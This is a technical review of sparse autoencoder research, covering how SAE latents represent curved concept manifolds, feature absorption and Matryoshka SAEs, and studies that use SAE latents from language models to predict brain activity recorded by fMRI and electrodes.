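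Suppose cold, mild and hot weather lie at 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. No ReLU latent can respond to mild weather alone, because any threshold that includes "mild" also includes "cold" or "hot". TopK has trouble too, because the three differ only in length.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives general conditions under which ReLU latents can isolate a concept. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region without dents that contains it. A single latent can isolate a concept only if the concept's convex hull doesn't touch the convex hull of everything else. A group of latents that must all be active together can isolate a concept if the concept's hull contains nothing else. Mild weather fails the first condition, because 2 lies between 1 and 3, but meets the second, since one latent can be active above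 1.5 and another below 2.5.

Bending the line into an arc lets a straight cut separate its middle from both ends. This is why a single latent can respond when a line of text has 35 to 55 characters but not when it has fewer or more. If Claude stored the character count along a straight line, an SAE could not have latents that resemble place cells.

To test their account, Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on clusters of points in a plane. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could isolate, but never exceeded 0.5 for one that no line could isolate. In a second test, five clusters had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than its number of dimensions, so no single k suited all five. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted by using more latents for clusters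 with more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, which measures the distances from an activation to a set of learned points and describes the activation using a few nearby points. Its latent values are never negative and add up to one. SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 on both kinds of cluster and had the most selective latents on photographs from ten classes. However, every item in these tests belonged to exactly one cluster or class, whereas a language model's activation usually contains several concepts.

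### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, assume that an activation is a sum of points from several manifolds. An ordinary direction is the special case where the manifold is a straight ray. They prove that landmark points like SpaDE's can't describe the manifolds separately, because each landmark fixes the values of all the concepts present. If two circular concepts each need 12 landmarks, covering every combination takes 12 × 12 = 144 landmarks, while 24 atoms that add together would be enough. On Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, compared with 84% or more for the other SAEs.

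An SAE with atoms that add can represent a manifold in two ways. In the first, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the space that contains the manifold, and the same group reconstructs every point on it. If that space has k dimensions and the SAE reconstructs the manifold well, capture follows when k atoms span the space exactly and the overlap between any two atoms in the dictionary is below

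1 / (2k − 1).

The limit is 1/3 for a circle in a plane and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions. The proof relies on an iterative solver that can use negative values, but an SAE's latents can't be negative. Sums of two atoms with nonnegative weights cover less than half of a plane, so a circle centred on zero needs at least three atoms.

The alternative is tiling, where each atom covers part of the manifold. Suppose evenly spaced atoms cover a circle of radius one and only one can be active at a time. The squared error is largest halfway between two atoms, where it is about 0.19 with 7 atoms, 0.05 with 14 and 0.01 with 28. A larger dictionary can therefore always reduce the error by dividing the circle into smaller pieces, and a curve has no natural point at which to stop. This is one cause of feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a larger SAE replace one latent of a smaller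 SAE.

In artificial data with 48 known shapes, TopK SAEs captured the shapes best within a narrow range of k. With a higher k, many redundant atoms were active for each point and individual atoms became less specific, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as temperature, colour and year. The reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as latents were added, well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. The SAEs had preserved the shapes but spread them over many partly redundant latents. For the year concept, most SAEs had some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, so a single latent could be active for 1953, 1963 and 1973.

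The SAEs also differed in their individual latents, as Paulo and Belrose had found for SAEs trained with different seeds. But when Bhalla and colleagues compared only the codes for points on one manifold, the codes matched closely across SAEs. Some of the latents that depend on the seed may therefore tile the same manifold in different ways.

To find which latents belong together, they used a model from physics that Elad Schneidman, William Bialek and colleagues had applied to neurons in the retina in 2006. With sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, the probability of a pattern is

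p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents. Links are positive between atoms that jointly span a manifold and negative between atoms that tile separate parts of it. In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, these links grouped the latents correctly, while the similarity between atoms, which Engels and colleagues had relied on, did not. Nine latents make a small test, but the method also turned up a manifold nobody had looked for, which represents the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

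### Groups and neighbours

The loss of a standard SAE gives no credit for using a coherent group of latents, but models of the visual cortex had included such a reward long before. Around 2000, Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer replaced the penalty on single units with one on groups. In a simple version, the penalty is

Σ √(sum of zᵢ² over the units in a group),

with the outer sum running over groups. This favours codes with few active groups but doesn't matter which units within a group are active. If two units have the values cos θ and sin θ, an L1 penalty varies between 1 and 1.41 around the circle and so favours points on the axes. The group penalty is 1 everywhere.

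When the model was trained on natural images, the units in each group became edge filters with similar positions and orientations but differently placed light and dark stripes. A group's total response therefore stayed much the same when the stripes in an image shifted. Complex cells in V1 behave this way, which the 1996 model had not explained. In topographic versions, the units lie on a sheet and the groups are overlapping neighbourhoods, so neighbouring units develop similar preferences, as neighbouring neurons do in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.

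These models connect units that are neighbours in the dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* connects neighbouring patches of an image instead. Vision transformers produce one activation per patch, and a standard SAE treats patches separately, much as it treats the tokens of a text. A latent for grass may then have holes in the middle of a lawn, where other latents take over. The proposed Spatial-SAE divides each patch's code into a smooth part s and a local part, and adds a penalty proportional to

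Σ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖², summed over neighbouring patches i and j.

If a latent has the values 1, 1, 0, 1 along four patches of lawn, the squared differences between neighboring patches add up to 2. If the third value were also 1, they would add up to 0. The local part favors large differences, so it can represent edges and small objects.

On artificial images with known concepts, the method recovered concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, the best TopK latents reached 65.4% of a supervised probe's F1 score in detecting labelled classes, up from 57.5%. Reconstruction was worse, especially in fine detail. A measure that compares codes within and across regions also rose, from 15.5 to 25.9, but the training penalty directly encourages similar codes in neighbouring patches, so the better detection of classes is stronger evidence that a prior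 suited to the data helps.

### Absorption: when a general latent goes silent

Concepts that form a tree cause a different problem, which David Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption in 2024. They studied SAE latents that seemed to respond to the first letter of a token. One responded to tokens that start with S, but not to "short". A probe could still read the first letter from the activation, so the model hadn't lost the information. A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its atom included part of the direction for "starts with S".

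Training favours it because, as with other atoms that represent combinations, one active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. Let p and q be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and q is the direction for the word "short". Suppose "sun" has the activation p and "short" has the activation p + q.

| Code for "short" | Value of the S latent | Value of the "short" latent | Atom of the "short" latent | Total activity |
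|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts | 1 | 1 | q | 2 |
| Absorbed | 0 | 1.41 | (p + q)/√2 | 1.41 |

Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly, and a one-pass encoder can easily produce the absorbed code. If the S latent's encoder row is p − q, its score is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short".

For two independent concepts, a sparser code needed a third latent for their combination. Here it doesn't, because "short" never appears without its first letter. Counting bits doesn't remove the incentive for absorption either if each latent is coded separately. If 10% of tokens start with S and a tenth of those are "short", the full code takes 0.55 bits per token and the absorbed one takes 0.52. The incentive disappears once the prior includes the tree. A code that first gives the initial letter, and indicates whether the token is "short" only if that letter is S, also takes about 0.52 bits and keeps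 both concepts.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed absorption in hundreds of SAEs and concluded that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity would not be enough to fix it. Absorption is easy to miss because every example that activates the S latent does start with S. The gap shows up only if one searches for examples that start with S but don't activate the latent. A latent for fraud could likewise fail to activate on one particular kind of fraud.

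Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and colleagues described in 2025, address this by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. Their loss includes the sum

Σ ‖x − (reconstruction from the first m latents)‖²,

taken over several values of m. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the S latent but not the one for "short". If the S latent stays silent on "short", the small dictionary's squared error is 2. If it is active at 1, the error is only 1, so silence now has a cost.

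On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than standard designs and were better at detecting and removing concepts using a few latents, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. Their small dictionaries can also mix correlated concepts because they have too few latents, a problem Chanin and colleagues later named feature hedging. If one in 20 S tokens is "short", the best single atom for S tokens is roughly p + 0.05q, which includes a trace of "short". Handling trees doesn't automatically help with curves, since Matryoshka SAEs were also among the five types that diluted manifolds in Bhalla and colleagues' tests.

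Costa and colleagues designed matching-pursuit SAEs on the assumption that a general concept's direction is perpendicular to those of its more specific versions, which can overlap with each other. The direction for "animal" would be perpendicular to those for "dog" and "cat", but "dog" and "cat" could be similar. The encoder suits this arrangement because it selects directions one at a time. It can select "animal", subtract it, then select "dog" from what is left and subtract that too, leaving little that matches "cat". On artificial trees of this kind, the method recovered the structure better than standard SAEs. In a model that processes both images and text, it found latents shared between the two, whereas standard SAEs mostly found separate latents for each.

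Chanin's less favourable results on Gemma 2 2B, where matching pursuit increased absorption, are compatible with this. For "short", the absorbing atom scores 1.41 and the S atom scores 1. The encoder picks the absorbing atom first, which leaves nothing to reconstruct. Choosing atoms in sequence helps when the dictionary already separates general from specific concepts, but does not prevent training from merging them.

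### When a direction is enough

Treating a concept as a direction works well for detecting a concept that is either absent or present to some degree. French text seems to fit this description, and so does each weekday taken separately. A direction can even be a good way to read a variable that lies on a curve, such as the character count, which a linear function predicts accurately.

It is much less reliable for changing that variable. On a circle of radius one, the straight path between two points 120° apart comes within 0.5 of the centre, so halfway along it the concept is only half as strong, and the model may never have produced such an activation. Adding a multiple of one atom can also move the activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with single latents is often unreliable. To move from one value to another, a researcher should first check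 that the values in between correspond to something the model represents, then follow the curve.

Researchers also go wrong when they use directions to count or list concepts. The character count is one quantity that Claude tracks, even though ten latents represent it, and a general concept may still be present when one latent is inactive. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" on the explanation. They could replace the ten latents with one curve because they knew what Claude was counting, but nobody has a reliable way to do this for a concept with no obvious scale.

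## Direct comparisons of sparse features with brain activity

Researchers can compare brains and language models directly by giving a person and a model the same sentences, then testing whether the model's activations predict the person's brain activity. Many other comparisons are analogies, such as the one between place cells and the latents for a character count.

### Encoding models

The standard method is an encoding model. Suppose someone hears 200 sentences during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. For each sentence, the scanner measures the response of every voxel, a small block of tissue containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. The researcher runs the same sentences through a language model, averages the activations over each sentence's tokens to get a vector x, and predicts a voxel's response as

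ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

Researchers fit the weights on, say, 160 of the sentences, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses on the other 40. With thousands of entries in x and only 160 sentences, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, but most predict responses to new sentences badly. Researchers therefore often use ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights. They may also divide the score by a noise ceiling, the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings. With a ceiling of 0.5, a correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.8.

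Critics object that predicting brain activity from a model's activations relates one black box to another. A high score means that something in the activation varies with the voxel's response, but the 2,304 weights don't show what, because the numbers they apply to have no labels. SAE latents help with this because a researcher can look up which texts activate the latents that best predict the response.

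### Latents and surprisal as predictors

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used brain recordings of eight people who heard 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a 7-tesla MRI scanner, which shows finer detail than the usual 3-tesla kind. They passed layer 12 activations from Gemma 2 2B through two published SAEs, a JumpReLU with about 16,000 latents and a Matryoshka with about 32,000, and averaged the latents over each sentence.

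They also added the sentence's average surprisal as a predictor and called the result an Augmented Sparse Encoding Model. A word's surprisal is −log₂ of the probability that the language model gave it, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Surprising sentences are usually harder to process, so including surprisal separately helps distinguish voxels that respond to difficulty from those that respond to content.

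For each voxel, a regression with an L1 penalty first selected a few latents, an average of 18 for the Matryoshka SAE. Ridge regression then fitted the voxel's responses using these latents and surprisal. The Matryoshka latents predicted responses about as well as the full activations, while the JumpReLU latents did somewhat worse.

An earlier analysis of the same recordings found that responses varied mainly with a sentence's difficulty and how abstract its meaning was. The new method recovered both patterns and added detail.

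| Voxels | Best predictors |
|---|---|
| Respond more to difficult sentences | surprisal alone |
| Respond more to abstract sentences | a latent for emotions (higher response) and one for scenery (lower response) |
| People-related group, mostly outside the language regions | latents for relationships, pronouns and people's actions |
| Frontal language regions | largely surprisal |
| Temporal language regions | surprisal and latents for content |

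The people-related group is the most original finding. Lepori and colleagues examined voxels that responded reliably but followed neither of the two known patterns. They found 32 for which the latents selected for one voxel also predicted the responses of the others. They then searched 1,490 other voxels for the same profile, without using the voxels' locations. In five participants, 80% of the voxels that fitted the profile were in the left temporoparietal junction, an area associated with reasoning about other people's thoughts. Of the voxels that the same latents predicted well but with different signs, only 23% were in that area. The other three participants had few or no matching voxels, and nobody had tested where the area for such reasoning was in each participant's brain.

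A latent can also predict a brain response for reasons unrelated to what activates it. One of the two latents selected most often in the language regions was active only on a sentence's first token, so its average over the sentence was lower when there were more tokens. For example, a value of 60 on the first token gives an average of 6 over ten tokens and 5 over twelve. Every sentence had the same number of words, so the number of tokens depended on how many words the model had to split into several tokens, which happens mainly with rare words. The voxels were probably responding to word frequency or difficulty.

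Across the language regions, the most useful latents came disproportionately from the first 128 in the Matryoshka SAE, which are its most general and make up 0.4% of its dictionary. Lepori and colleagues see this as a deeper correspondence between the brain and the model than prediction accuracy alone would show. They also acknowledge that a voxel is a coarse measurement. If one neuron in a voxel responded only to Halle Berry, its signal would be lost among those of hundreds of thousands of other neurons, so the preference for broad latents may partly result from the scanner's limited resolution.

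### Semantic latents and a map of the cortex

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to explain why the middle layers of language models usually predict brain activity best. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B and used fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. GPT-4 sorted the latents into semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related and other types, and two graduate students checked a sample.

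At layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, semantic latents alone reached a correlation of r = 0.285, or 94% of the 0.304 that all latents reached together. The comparisons show that this doesn't mean the other types contributed only 6%.

| Latents used | Correlation | Share of 0.304 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.304 | 100% |
| Semantic | 0.285 | 94% |
| Random, with the same total variance | 0.213 | 70% |
| Random, the same number | 0.198 | 65% |
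| All except semantic | 0.189 | 62% |

The types overlap in what they predict, so their shares add up to more than 100%. A better measure is how much the explained variance falls when one type is left out and the rest are refitted. Leaving out semantic latents removed 52% of the variance that the full set explained. Semantic content was clearly the largest contributor, but the full set explained only about 9% of the variance in the recordings (0.304²).

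In the more ambitious test, Guo and colleagues used three earlier lines of brain research to predict which of five language regions would respond most to each of five kinds of meaning, such as emotion or space. They marked ten of the 25 possible pairings as expected. These predictions correlated with the measured scores at ρ = 0.72, and the highest possible correlation was about 0.85 because each prediction was only a yes or a no. Six of the seven statistically significant pairings were among the ten expected ones, compared with about three by chance. Ratings of single words for properties such as concreteness gave a correlation of only 0.31, which suggests that the latents captured something about meaning in context.

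The work comes from a small team, who thank reviewers at CoNLL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. Some of its figures need clarification. Setting the semantic latents to their averages reportedly lowered explained variance by 0.14, although all latents together explained only 0.092, which is possible only if the measure can be negative. The text also lists eight pairings when describing the seven significant ones. Eighteen of the 25 pairings weren't significant, so the map is plausible but incomplete.

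It also seems to conflict with Lepori and colleagues' results. They found that latents selected for a voxel in one language region predicted voxels in other regions almost as well as voxels in the same region (0.50 against 0.51), which suggests that the regions share a common set of features and are not divided by topic. The choice of regions may explain part of the difference, since Guo and colleagues included areas beyond the five that Lepori and colleagues studied. Running both analyses on the same voxels would show whether the results conflict.

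Guo and colleagues also report an exploratory test of predictive coding. They predicted each latent from a matching latent four layers earlier and subtracted the prediction. Adding the remainders to the semantic latents raised the correlation from 0.285 to 0.303, which is no better than the 0.304 from using all the latents. The remainders also measure what changed between layers, not how unexpected a word's meaning was in its context.

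### Sparse decompositions of neural recordings

Researchers have also brought these methods back from language models to neuroscience. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), David Klindt and colleagues searched the activity of image-recognition networks for directions that responded most strongly to images with something visible in common. Some of these directions were easier to interpret than individual neurons in the networks. The researchers found broadly similar results in recordings from visual areas of the brain, which fits the idea that brains also use superposition.

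Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a method designed for the timing of spikes, Deconvolutional Unrolled Neural Learning (DUNL). It models a neuron's activity as a sum of response shapes, called kernels, that start at particular moments with particular strengths:

activity at time t = f(baseline + Σₖ Σₛ hₖ(s) zₖ(t − s)).

Here hₖ is the kth kernel, s is the time since an event, zₖ gives the events' times and strengths and is mostly zero, and f converts the sum into an expected spike count. The kernels serve as atoms, but each describes a response over time instead of a pattern across units.

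Dopamine neurons, for example, respond both to an event's salience, or how noticeable it is, and to its value. Suppose the salience kernel adds 4, 1 and 0 spikes in three successive intervals, and the value kernel adds 0, 2 and 2. An event with salience 1 and value 0.5 then adds 4, 2 and 1 spikes, while one with salience 0.6 and value 1 adds 2.4, 2.6 and 2. Both events add seven spikes, so a total count can't distinguish them, but fitting the two kernels to the spikes' timing can. Ba reports that DUNL separated salience from value in this way on single trials, without pooling neurons.

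DUNL's encoder repeats the steps of a sparse-coding solver, so it keeps the competition that a one-pass SAE leaves out. In *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice*, it took 100 such steps. The researchers also gave it the times of the odour pulses and set it to learn one kernel for each neuron. This made the problem much easier than an SAE's, since DUNL only had to find the shape and strength of each response, not what the neuron was responding to. Even so, Ba asks whether such methods find the true components. A person still has to label the components, as with SAE latents.

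*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) later applied a TopK SAE to POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. It presents this as the first use of SAEs on transformers trained on neural data. The latents describe the transformer's activations, so a latent that responds to one orientation shows how the transformer organises the recordings but doesn't establish that the cortex has a corresponding unit.

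### Shared axes and shared content

Two systems can contain the same information but divide it among their units differently. Suppose a brain has one neuron for faces and one for places, while a network has one unit for the sum of those two signals and one for their difference. If the signals are independent and equally strong, each unit's correlation with its best match is only 0.71. A linear map can still predict either system perfectly from the other, because one is a rotation of the other.

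In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) ask whether it matters how a representation is divided among neurons. In a 2024 preprint, Khosla and colleagues had compared individual units instead of whole populations. They reported that both brains and networks that process images or sound favour certain axes over rotated versions of them, and that the brains' axes partly match the networks'. This supports comparing single neurons in the brain with single units in such networks.

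One possible cause is the nonlinear function that each model neuron applies to its own input, since rotating the inputs would change the result. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tested this idea by training image classifiers while encouraging or discouraging alignment with the axes of another network. The explanation could apply to model neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, but it doesn't apply to the residual stream, the shared activation that passes from layer to layer. Layers read this activation through learned matrices, so in principle one could rotate it and adjust the matrices without changing the output.

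Superposition makes comparisons harder even when the concepts are identical. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, assume that two systems compress the same n source variables into m units each, through different matrices A and B. A common measure, representational similarity analysis, asks whether pairs of inputs that are alike in one system are also alike in the other. They prove that with enough data, its score depends only on AᵀA and BᵀB. If the matrices are random and independent, the expected score is roughly

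m / (m + n).

With 1,000 shared variables and 100 units in each system, the score is about 0.09, even though the systems differ only in how they compress the variables. If the systems instead have 500 units each and share only half of their 1,000 variables, the same reasoning gives about 0.17, so the pair with less in common scores higher. Linear regression, which encoding models rely on, has a similar problem.

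SAEs can undo part of this distortion. In simulations, SAEs that had no access to the true variables restored much of the lost similarity, as long as the variables were sparse enough to recover. Liu and colleagues also found that for most pairs of layers in two image models, one model's latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, they trained the SAEs on both models jointly and rewarded each model's latents for reconstructing the other's activations, which favours this result. They didn't test brain recordings, and they note that neurons in different animals often have similar preferences, so brains may not compress information in unrelated ways.

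### Where the analogy weakens

Even if brains and transformers represent the same content, different pressures may shape how they represent it. Some of the main differences weaken particular inferences from brain to model.

| Brain | Transformer | Inference that becomes weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons send noisy spikes | Activations are almost exactly repeatable | Models need sparse or redundant codes to resist noise |
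| Each spike uses energy | A large number takes no more energy to compute than a zero | Activations are sparse because brain activity is |
| Firing rates can't be negative | Entries of the residual stream can be | Each unit should represent one variable |
| Signals circulate between neurons | Each token passes through a fixed series of layers | Overlapping concepts compete inside the model until a code settles |
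| Most connections are short | Any entry can influence any unit in the next layer | Related concepts occupy neighbouring units |
| Neurons' own axes seem to matter | The residual stream has no built-in axes | A single entry should behave like a concept cell |
| People learn by acting in the world | Initial training consists of predicting text | The two systems have the same concepts |

The differences in energy and sign are especially important for SAEs. Levy and Baxter's argument for sparse activity depends on the energy a spike uses, and the proof that nonnegative units tend to separate variables depends on their activity never being negative. Neither argument applies to the residual stream. The case for sparse latents there has to rest on language itself, since any one passage involves only a few of the things people write about, and it doesn't depend on findings about the brain.

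A transformer's lack of recurrence weakens the analogy with the brain only by removing a reason to expect competition, because a network without loops can still imitate several rounds of competition over several layers. Local wiring helps explain why neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex often have similar preferences. There is no similar reason to expect this of neighbouring entries in a transformer's activation, since shuffling the entries, with matching changes to the weights, would leave the output unchanged.

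The difference in the last row of the table affects which concepts an SAE should find. Claude's count of the characters in a line helps it predict text, but has no obvious counterpart in a person listening to a story. Conversely, a child connects words with sights, actions and other people. Language models also read far more than any person could. Transformers can look back at thousands of earlier tokens exactly, whereas listeners have to condense what they heard.

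### The case for a shared population code

Despite these differences, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* that brains and language models have converged on the same format for language. Both represent a word in context as a pattern of activity across many units, and relations between words as distances and directions between these patterns. Nastase and colleagues don't claim that the two systems use the same learning rule or circuits.

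Their strongest evidence comes from electrodes in or on the brain, which measure activity much faster than fMRI. In one study, a linear map from a language model to the inferior frontal gyrus, a language area, predicted activity patterns for words that weren't used to fit the map. Another study used about 100 hours of natural conversation. Internal vectors from Whisper, a speech-to-text model, predicted brain activity much better than labels for speech sounds or parts of speech did. Vectors for speech did best in areas for hearing and articulation, and vectors for words in context did best in higher language areas. Many electrodes picked up both kinds of information.

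The argument also covers syntax. Recent studies find both grammar and word meaning represented throughout the language network, although researchers have long looked for a separate area for each. Nastase and colleagues would expect this from a population code in which the same units represent many kinds of structure. They regard concept cells and the selective language deficits that can follow local brain damage as apparent exceptions, and suggest that language models with sparser activity and a spatial layout might help explain them.

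This is good evidence against theories in which the brain uses only discrete symbols for phonemes and grammatical categories. It is weaker evidence for one particular population code, because vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries can easily outperform a few hand-made labels. Speech sounds, grammar, meaning and predictability also vary together in natural conversation, so a vector can predict a brain response through a property that only correlates with the one the brain uses. Nastase and colleagues warn against reading grammatical rules into a model just because someone can decode them from its activations. The same caution applies to SAE latents that predict a voxel's response.

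A good score on new sentences does show that the model's activations contain information that is also present in the brain's response, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It can't show whether either system represents that information with single units, a few units or a dense pattern. If R is a rotation, then replacing the activation x with Rx and the weights w with Rw leaves every prediction unchanged:

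(Rw)·(Rx) = w·x.

The rotation also leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so ridge regression gives exactly the same score. A vector whose entries each stood for one concept would do no better than a rotated version whose entries each mixed all the concepts.

Methods that select a few latents do depend on the axes, so they could favour a sparse code. But so far, latents have predicted fMRI responses only about as well as full activations. Since each voxel combines the activity of many neurons, this result isn't evidence for or against sparse coding in individual cells. A stronger test would be whether a few latents predict recordings of individual neurons better than equally small sets of directions from a rotated dictionary do.
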